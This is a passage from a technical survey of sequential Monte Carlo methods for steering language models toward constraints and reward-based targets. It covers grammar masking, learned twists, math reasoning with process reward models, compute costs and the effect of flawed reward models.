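- In data science, the model writes Python code. The slow check runs the unfinished program on the task's test case and looks for runtime errors. There is no grammar mask, because the model rarely makes syntax errors.
- In text-to-SQL, it turns a question into a database query. The slow check confirms that each column belongs to a table in the query.
- In goal inference, it translates a description of a block-stacking goal into a formal language. The slow check simulates a correct plan and compares the result with the goal written so far.
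- In molecule synthesis, it writes chemical formulas as text. The slow check looks for invalid molecules, and the score is a standard measure of drug-likeness from 0 to 1.

The scores below are for runs with ten particles, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for data science and 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the other tasks. Each score is the proportion of correct answers, except in molecule synthesis.

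| Method | Data science | Text-to-SQL | Goal inference | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.213 | 0.531 | 0.063 | 0.132 |
| Grammar mask | – | 0.559 | 0.086 | 0.189 |
| Mask and weights | – | 0.597 | 0.083 | 0.228 |
| Mask, weights and resampling | – | 0.596 | 0.401 | 0.205 |
| Mask, weights and slow check | 0.346 | 0.618 | 0.257 | 0.404 |
| All of these (full SMC) | 0.407 | 0.620 | 0.419 | 0.577 |

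Correcting the mask's distortion brought modest gains. Loula and colleagues suggest that the distortion may be milder in code-like output than in ordinary prose. Resampling helped a great deal on the molecule and goal inference tasks but made no difference on SQL. In goal inference, resampling with the grammar alone reached 0.401, so the simulated plan added little. The plan helped more with a 1-billion-parameter model, raising the score from 0.052 to 0.125.

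Two of the slow checks rely on information from the evaluation, a correct plan in one and a test case in the other. Someone with a new problem may have neither, so comparing the method with the base model overstates its benefit in those domains. A fairer comparison is with the version that applies the same checks without resampling. Adding resampling raises the data science score from 0.346 to 0.407, but the confidence intervals overlap. In every domain except goal inference, full SMC with five particles scored about as well as or better than the version without resampling did with fifty.

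Small steered models outscored models about eight times their size in three of the four domains. An 8-billion-parameter model with full SMC scored 0.285 in data science, against 0.213 for the unsteered 70-billion-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.517 on molecules and 0.125 on goals, against 0.189 and 0.086 for the 8-billion-parameter model with a grammar mask. In text-to-SQL, the small model scored 0.348, clearly below the larger one. The larger models had no slow checks in these comparisons, and with full SMC they outscored the small models.

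Loula and colleagues attribute the gains to more accurate sampling. To test this, they estimated how close each method came to the target on one typical problem per domain. The estimate treats a whole run as one draw from a larger space, as particle MCMC does, though they take the idea from a 2009 paper by Andrieu and Roberts. Resampling brought the output closer to the target in data science and goal inference. It made no significant difference for molecules, where it had raised the score most, so more accurate sampling may not explain the whole gain.

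They also tried Lew and colleagues' resampling scheme on text-to-SQL. It scored 0.607, compared with 0.620 for ordinary resampling with fewer particles. The intervals overlap, but there is no sign that the more elaborate scheme helps.

### Programs and targets from other models

Until then, a person had to write the potentials for each kind of task. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to do this instead. GPT-4o reads the request and writes a LLaMPPL program, which steers a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. If the program crashes, GPT-4o receives the error and tries again.

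On sentences with rules about length and word position, the small model alone met the constraints 4% of the time and GPT-4o 24%. The small model steered with 32 particles met them 81% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 95% without steering. On a set of harder puzzles, such as poems and budgets, the small model alone scored 8%, GPT-4o 25%, the steered small model 42% and o1 82%. The same programs run without resampling met the sentence rules 87% of the time, so SMC was not always the best way to run them.

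Another model rated the coherence of the steered sentences at 5.7 out of 10, compared with 9.0 for the small model's unsteered sentences, most of which were invalid. Ratings rose with more particles, which suggests that part of the loss comes from approximate sampling rather than the constraints themselves. On one task, however, using more than eight particles lowered the success rate. The programs resampled after every word, and the required words were improbable under the prompt used for weighting, so resampling removed the particles that contained them.

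In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the target instead. They extended prompt intersection to combinations of several prompts or models, with no outside rule. The target is proportional to a function of the probabilities that each prompt or model assigns to the whole text, such as their product, minimum or average. Both this paper and the one by Grand and colleagues cite the 2001 volume that Doucet co-edited, and Chan and colleagues also cite the 2006 paper on SMC samplers.

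Their demonstration shows the same difference between masking and conditioning when two prompts are combined. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two prompts' probabilities token by token favored bland answers such as "a great guy", because each word is likely under both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole answers favored "Carl Sagan". Across 200 answers, the model's probabilities for a prompt that asked for a physicist and author had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-answer scores and 0.090 with the token-by-token scores.

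The benefits on benchmarks were uneven. On a word-sorting task, Llama scored 37.1% with the better of two prompts and 43.2% with the two combined by the minimum. On grade-school math, Qwen scored 84.8% with the better prompt and 79.1% with the same combination. Averaging can't beat the better prompt in theory, because its expected accuracy is the average of the two prompts' accuracies. Chan and colleagues tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and warn that the results may not hold for reasoning models or larger ones.

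### The cost, and a way to check fewer tokens

One objection to these methods is that they take too much computation. Loula and colleagues call their overhead minimal, and their slow checks added at most about 31 milliseconds per token on average, but that figure excludes the work of generating ten texts instead of one. In Chan and colleagues' measurements of whole runs, Llama took 0.33 seconds to write one structured document from a single prompt, 1.93 seconds with two prompts combined token by token, 4.62 seconds with SMC and ten particles, and 19.54 seconds with 75 particles. Combining models with different vocabularies requires working byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds with ten particles.

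The mask can be a large expense too, if each check is slow and the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid most of the checks:

1. Draw a token from the base model and check it. If the rule forbids it, remove it from the vocabulary, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again. The first token to pass extends the particle.
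2. Continue in the same way, without restoring the rejected tokens, until a token passes again. It may be the same one.
3. Estimate the total probability of the allowed tokens as (1 − r)/(n + 1). Here r is the base model's total probability for the tokens rejected in step 1, and n is the number of tokens rejected in both steps.

The first step gives exactly the same distribution as a full mask. The other two steps estimate the weight, which a full mask would calculate by adding up the probabilities of all the allowed tokens. Suppose the rule forbids a single token with probability 0.2. Both draws pass on the first try 64% of the time, giving an estimate of 1. The forbidden token comes up in the second step 16% of the time, giving 0.5, and in the first step 20% of the time, giving 0.4. The average is 0.64 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.8, the correct value. SMC remains valid when unbiased estimates replace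 exact weights.

On a pattern-matching task, the sampler typically checked two or three tokens per step. It took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 for a full mask, making it about 50 times faster with no loss of accuracy. Lipkin and colleagues then used the sampler inside SMC on five tasks. The table gives accuracy, or drug-likeness for molecules, and seconds per problem.

| Task | One text, masked | Ten texts, failures discarded | SMC, five particles |
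|---|---|---|---|
| JSON documents | 0.781 (3.78 s) | 0.845 (6.24 s) | 0.903 (10.51 s) |
| Text-to-SQL | 0.569 (1.07 s) | 0.600 (2.76 s) | 0.608 (5.33 s) |
| Goal inference | 0.180 (0.77 s) | 0.205 (4.55 s) | 0.528 (2.62 s) |
| Molecules | 0.568 (0.58 s) | 0.539 (1.96 s) | 0.568 (1.52 s) |
| Pattern matching | 0.993 (0.13 s) | 0.781 (0.28 s) | 0.990 (0.36 s) |

In goal inference, SMC was faster and far more accurate than generating ten texts and discarding the failures. In text-to-SQL, discarding did almost as well in about half the time. For molecules and patterns, SMC did no better than a single masked text. The checks in those two tasks allow a beginning only if a valid ending exists, so masking alone never reaches a dead end. Masking can still produce valid texts in the wrong proportions, as in the two-token example, but these scores do not measure that.

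## Steering toward preferences: Zhao et al. and later work

A program can check a partial database query, but most measures of quality apply only to finished text. A reward model, for example, is a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and it gives a complete answer x a single score r(x). Because this score is not available at intermediate steps, SMC needs an estimate of it to guide sampling. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, showed how to learn such an estimate and how to measure the accuracy of the resulting samples.

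### The target that reinforcement learning aims at

Developers often build preferences into a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They retrain it to earn a higher average reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The retrained model q should maximise

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − (1/β) KL(q‖p0)

where KL(q‖p0) is the average of log(q(x)/p0(x)) over texts drawn from q. A larger β means a weaker penalty. Now let the potential be φ(x) = exp(βr(x)), so that σ(x) = p0(x) exp(βr(x)) / Z. Solving this for r and substituting it into J gives

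J(q) = (1/β) [log Z − KL(q‖σ)]

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible q is σ. Reinforcement learning trains a network to approximate σ, while SMC draws approximate samples from σ without changing the base model. With β = 2, each extra point of reward multiplies a text's probability relative to the base model by about 7.4.

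### Learned twists

Lew and colleagues' sampler looked at most a few tokens ahead. Zhao and colleagues instead train a neural network ψ to approximate the optimal twist, the potential that an unfinished text can be expected to earn. After drawing a token from any proposal q, the sampler multiplies the particle's weight by

wₜ = [p0(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)] · [ψₜ(x₁ … xₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

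At the last step, the true potential φ replaces ψ, so the intermediate twists cancel over a whole text and leave the ordinary importance weight, p0(x)φ(x)/q(x).

If the proposal is proportional to p0 · ψₜ, as before, sampling the last token could require a separate run of the reward model for each token in the vocabulary to evaluate φ. Zhao and colleagues instead sample that token using a learned approximation of φ, then correct the weight with the true φ.

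Their training method, contrastive twist learning, compares two distributions over unfinished texts. One is σ(x₁ … xₜ), the beginnings of texts from the target. The other is πₜ, proportional to p0 · ψₜ, which the current twist implies. Training minimises the sum over t of KL(σ‖πₜ), and each update moves the network's parameters in the direction

Σₜ { E_σ[∇ log ψₜ] − E_πₜ[∇ log ψₜ] }

The first term raises the twist on beginnings that occur in the target, and the second lowers it on beginnings that the current twist favors. The two terms cancel when the distributions agree. In the earlier two-token example, training would push the twists for A and B toward a ratio of 0.1 to 0.9, which gives the correct 50% share at once.

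The first term requires samples from σ. When exact samples are unavailable, Zhao and colleagues generate whole texts with the current sampler, weight them by the true potential, and truncate them at each length t. The second term uses weights from the twist instead. Learning can still start slowly if none of the sampled texts has a high potential.

They chose this direction of the KL divergence because it heavily penalises a twist that gives too little probability to beginnings found in the target. Such a twist could make SMC discard good texts early.

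### Twists as value functions

With φ = exp(βr), the logarithm of the optimal twist divided by β is what reinforcement learning researchers call a soft value function, V. The backward recursion for the twist becomes

V(x₁ … xₜ) = (1/β) log Σᵥ p0(v | x₁ … xₜ) exp(βV(x₁ … xₜ, v))

The soft value differs from the average reward. Suppose β is 1, one beginning leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another always leads to 1.2. The average rewards are 1 and 1.2, but the soft values are about 1.43 and 1.2, so the twist gives more weight to the first beginning.

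Because of this match, reinforcement learning methods can also train twists. One such method penalises violations of the recursion. Researchers had also trained classifiers for this purpose. SIXO trains one to distinguish the beginnings of target texts from those of base-model texts, and FUDGE trains one to predict from a text's beginning whether the finished text will meet the condition.

### Measuring the distance from the target

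To the lower bound on log Z that the average of log Ẑ provides, Zhao and colleagues added an upper bound. It uses the particle MCMC identity σ̃(run)/q(run) = Ẑ/Z, which compares a run's probability under the artificial target with its probability under SMC. Taking logarithms and averaging over each distribution in turn gives

E_q[log Ẑ] = log Z − KL(q‖σ̃)

E_σ̃[log Ẑ] = log Z + KL(σ̃‖q)

Taking an exact sample from σ and running conditional SMC around it produces a run from σ̃. The gap between the two averages is the sum of the two divergences. A single text chosen from an SMC run is at least as close to σ as the whole run is to σ̃, so the text's divergences from σ in the two directions add up to at most the gap. If the averages are −9.2 and −9.0, that limit is 0.2.

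The upper bound requires an exact sample. Rejection sampling can supply one if good texts are not too rare. For infilling, where the task is to write the words before a given continuation, the base model can supply one directly by writing a long text. The last few tokens become the given continuation, and the tokens before them are an exact sample.

A good estimate of log Z also makes it possible to grade a retrained model q, in both directions:

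KL(q‖σ) = E_q[log(q(x) / (p0(x)φ(x)))] + log Z

KL(σ‖q) = E_σ[log(p0(x)φ(x) / q(x))] − log Z

The first divergence is high when q often generates texts that are rare under σ, and the second is high when q rarely or never generates texts that are likely under σ. A model that always generated the same good text could have a modest first divergence, but its second would be infinite.

### What the paper takes from Doucet

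Doucet's influence is more direct here than in Lew and colleagues' paper. Zhao and colleagues cite six works that he co-wrote or co-edited:

- The 2001 volume supplies the general SMC framework and the standard setting of hidden states and measurements.
- The 2006 paper on SMC samplers, with Del Moral and Jasra, is another source for the general framework.
- The 2010 paper with Briers and Maskell uses information from later measurements to choose intermediate distributions, as twists do.
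- The 2010 particle MCMC paper supplies the enlarged space behind the bounds on log Z.
- *Filtering Variational Objectives* (2017), with Maddison and others, supports the same argument about the enlarged space and the claim that the bounds tighten as particles are added.
- The controlled SMC paper is a precedent for linking twists to reinforcement learning.

The contrastive training method and the upper bound were new.

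### The 2024 experiments

Zhao and colleagues used models that were small even then. Their first test estimated how often TinyStories, a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, produced stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of stories to find one. Importance sampling from the base model generally found none. SMC with learned twists and the base model as the proposal gave tight bounds on log Z, but only with many particles.

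Drawing tokens in proportion to p0 · ψₜ gave tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Once the proposal used the twists, resampling made no difference. This fits the theory, since resampling has little effect when accurate twists make the weights nearly equal. It also means that most of the gain came from the learned proposal rather than the particle filter.

The next tests compared ways of training a sampler. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, minimises KL(q‖σ), while distributional policy gradient minimises KL(σ‖q). In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Medium had to write one-star reviews. In the infilling task, a TinyStories model had to write 15 tokens leading up to ten given tokens. Each cell gives KL(q‖σ) followed by KL(σ‖q), and lower is better.

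| Method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.93, 8.87 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71, 1.98 | 0.73, 0.59 | 20.34, 7.43 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.27, 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.37, 14.07 |

Contrastive twists were clearly best only on sentiment. On toxicity, PPO was best in the direction of KL divergence that it optimizes, and contrastive twists were slightly better in the other. Distributional policy gradient did best on infilling, where exact samples were available for training. All these results come from single texts drawn without resampling, so they are evidence about learned proposals, not about SMC. The method also requires training a twist network, even though the base model stays fixed.

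*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a method that uses a learned proposal to find low-reward outputs, then trains the model to make them less likely. In a proof of concept, the method achieved a better tradeoff between average performance and the probability of bad outputs than other reinforcement learning methods.

### Mathematics, one step at a time

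Resampling matters more when the proposal cannot use the twist. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) treated each line of a solution as one step. There are too many possible next lines to sum p0 · ψ over all of them, so they drew lines from the base model and used the twist only to weight them.

They trained a value network with Zhao and colleagues' contrastive method to estimate the probability V that an unfinished solution will end in the right answer. When the base model is the proposal, however, √V is the twist that minimizes the variance of the next weight. If two unfinished solutions have success rates of 4% and 64%, the second's twist value is 16 times the first's under V but only 4 times under √V. The smaller ratio keeps more of the weak solutions, whose occasional successes would otherwise carry very large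 weights. √V also gave better results than V in their tests.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models and generated 240 solutions per problem, resampling at most five times. They then chose an answer by vote, counting solutions equally or weighting them by a learned score. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems.

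| Method | Llemma, GSM8K | Llemma, MATH500 | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples, equal vote | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary samples, best weighted vote | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 55.2 |
| Twisted SMC, equal vote | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
| Twisted SMC, weighted vote | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

When all votes counted equally, SMC added about three points on MATH500 and three to six on GSM8K. The comparison fixes the number of solutions but not the running time. Steps vary in length, so some particles must wait for others before each resampling.

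Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, skipped the training and used an existing process reward model, which scores unfinished solutions. After each step, they resampled the particles with probability proportional to the exponential of their scores. With a budget of 64 solutions per problem, they obtained these MATH500 scores:

| Model | One answer | Weighted best of 64 | Parallel beam search | Particle filter |
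|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama, 8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen Math, 1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen Math, 7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The last score equals that of o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. On 30 problems from the AIME, a harder competition, the same steered model solved seven and o1-preview solved twelve. Puri and colleagues report that beam search needed a budget 4 to 16 times as large to match the particle filter. The reward model had 7 billion parameters, so the full system was much larger than the 1-billion-parameter model it steered.

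They also tried particle Gibbs on 100 questions and found no marked benefit over a single particle filter with the same budget. Several independent filters with 16 particles each did better overall than one large filter.

Their algorithm weights particles as Zhao and colleagues do, except that it doesn't divide a particle's new score by its old one, so a high early score counts again at every later step. The final solutions therefore follow the base model's probability times the product of all the step scores, rather than times the final score alone.

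### Errors in the partial scores

Reward models often score unfinished solutions too high. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* when they compared a process reward model's scores with how often the solutions turned out to be right. The particle filter also committed to a few solutions before there was much evidence for them. To counter this, they flatten the resampling probabilities during the first half of a solution whenever the effective sample size is low.

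On 128 problems from MATH500, this raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.15% to 66.42%, or eight more problems solved. A 7-billion-parameter model solved only one more. Beam search with the smaller model scored 62.50%, higher than the plain particle filter, so the filter's advantage in Puri and colleagues' tests does not hold everywhere.

How accurate do the partial scores have to be? Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, answer in terms of the Bellman error ε. The score of any unfinished text must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the average score of its continuations one step later. If one step can change the score by at most a factor of L, then SMC over T steps comes within a distance δ of the target when the number of particles is at least

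N = L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

With 100 steps, the factor containing ε is about 370 if ε is 0.01 and about 4 × 10²⁴ if ε is 0.1. The required computation therefore grows polynomially in T, rather than exponentially, if the error is of order 1/T. Zhu and Lu also prove that, in the worst case, the computation required by any sampler that relies on such scores grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3).

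The formula guarantees that N particles are enough, but far fewer may also work. Its assumptions are strict, because the error limit must hold for every possible unfinished text and the limit on L rules out potentials that can be zero, including right-or-wrong scores.

The same analysis suggests correcting a single particle with Metropolis–Hastings steps instead of adding more particles. Without correction, a single particle guided by imperfect scores cannot get arbitrarily close to the target. Zhu and Lu calculate the acceptance probability on an enlarged space, much as particle MCMC does. The number of correction steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, whereas the number of particles in their SMC bound grows in proportion to 1/δ.

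### Diversity and compute

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested SMC against a method that uses no resampling, so its different outputs share no ancestors. At each step, this method draws a candidate from the base model and accepts it with a probability that depends on the candidate's estimated value and a learned threshold. If it rejects the candidate, it draws another.

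They asked the diffusion model LLaDA for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C, and gave a third of a point for each correct letter. Unguided stories averaged 0.766. With strong guidance, the new method averaged 0.917 and used 1.59 times as much computation as an unguided story. Picking the better of two stories averaged 0.893.

SMC used the same value estimates as the new method. For a given number of particles, it gained reward only by resampling more readily, and the final stories then had fewer distinct four-word sequences. Its reward also rose more slowly with computation than the reward from combining the new method with picking the best of several outputs. Even with the best resampling threshold for each number of particles, SMC's distribution of rewards was further from the intended one than the new method's was.

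Madhow and colleagues counted the compute for all of SMC's particles but only one of its outputs. That is reasonable for a chatbot that needs one reply, but too harsh on SMC when a user wants many samples, although near-duplicates are worth less to that user. The comparison covers one prompt, one simple reward and a diffusion model, so the result may differ for models that generate text from left to right.

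### When the reward itself is wrong

Errors in the partial scores increase the computation needed, but enough particles can overcome them if the weights are correct. An error in the final reward changes the target distribution σ itself. If the reward model overrates a text x by e(x), the probability of x under σ increases by a factor of exp(βe(x)) relative to correctly rated texts.

Suppose ordinary texts score 0, and one text in 10,000 is worthless but scores 3 because of a flaw in the reward model. With β = 1, such texts make up about 0.2% of the target distribution. With β = 4, they make up about 94%. A batch of 100 texts from the base model has only a 1% chance of containing one, so a weak sampler would usually miss the flaw. A twist trained on the same reward would steer sampling toward such texts.

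Puri and colleagues argue that sampling is safer than search because it relies on the reward only to a degree. The example supports them when β is small, because a search for the highest score picks the worthless text whenever it finds it, while an exact sampler rarely does. Their evidence is mostly better benchmark scores. They also compared several reward models on 100 questions, and one that did poorly with few particles matched the best one with more, but they did not test rewards that favor wrong answers.

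Neither Zhu and Lu's guarantees nor Zhao and colleagues' bounds can reveal a faulty reward. The guarantees take the final reward as given, and the bounds measure the distance to σ, which the reward defines. Finding the fault requires a separate check on the texts, such as human judgment or a measure not used in the steering.
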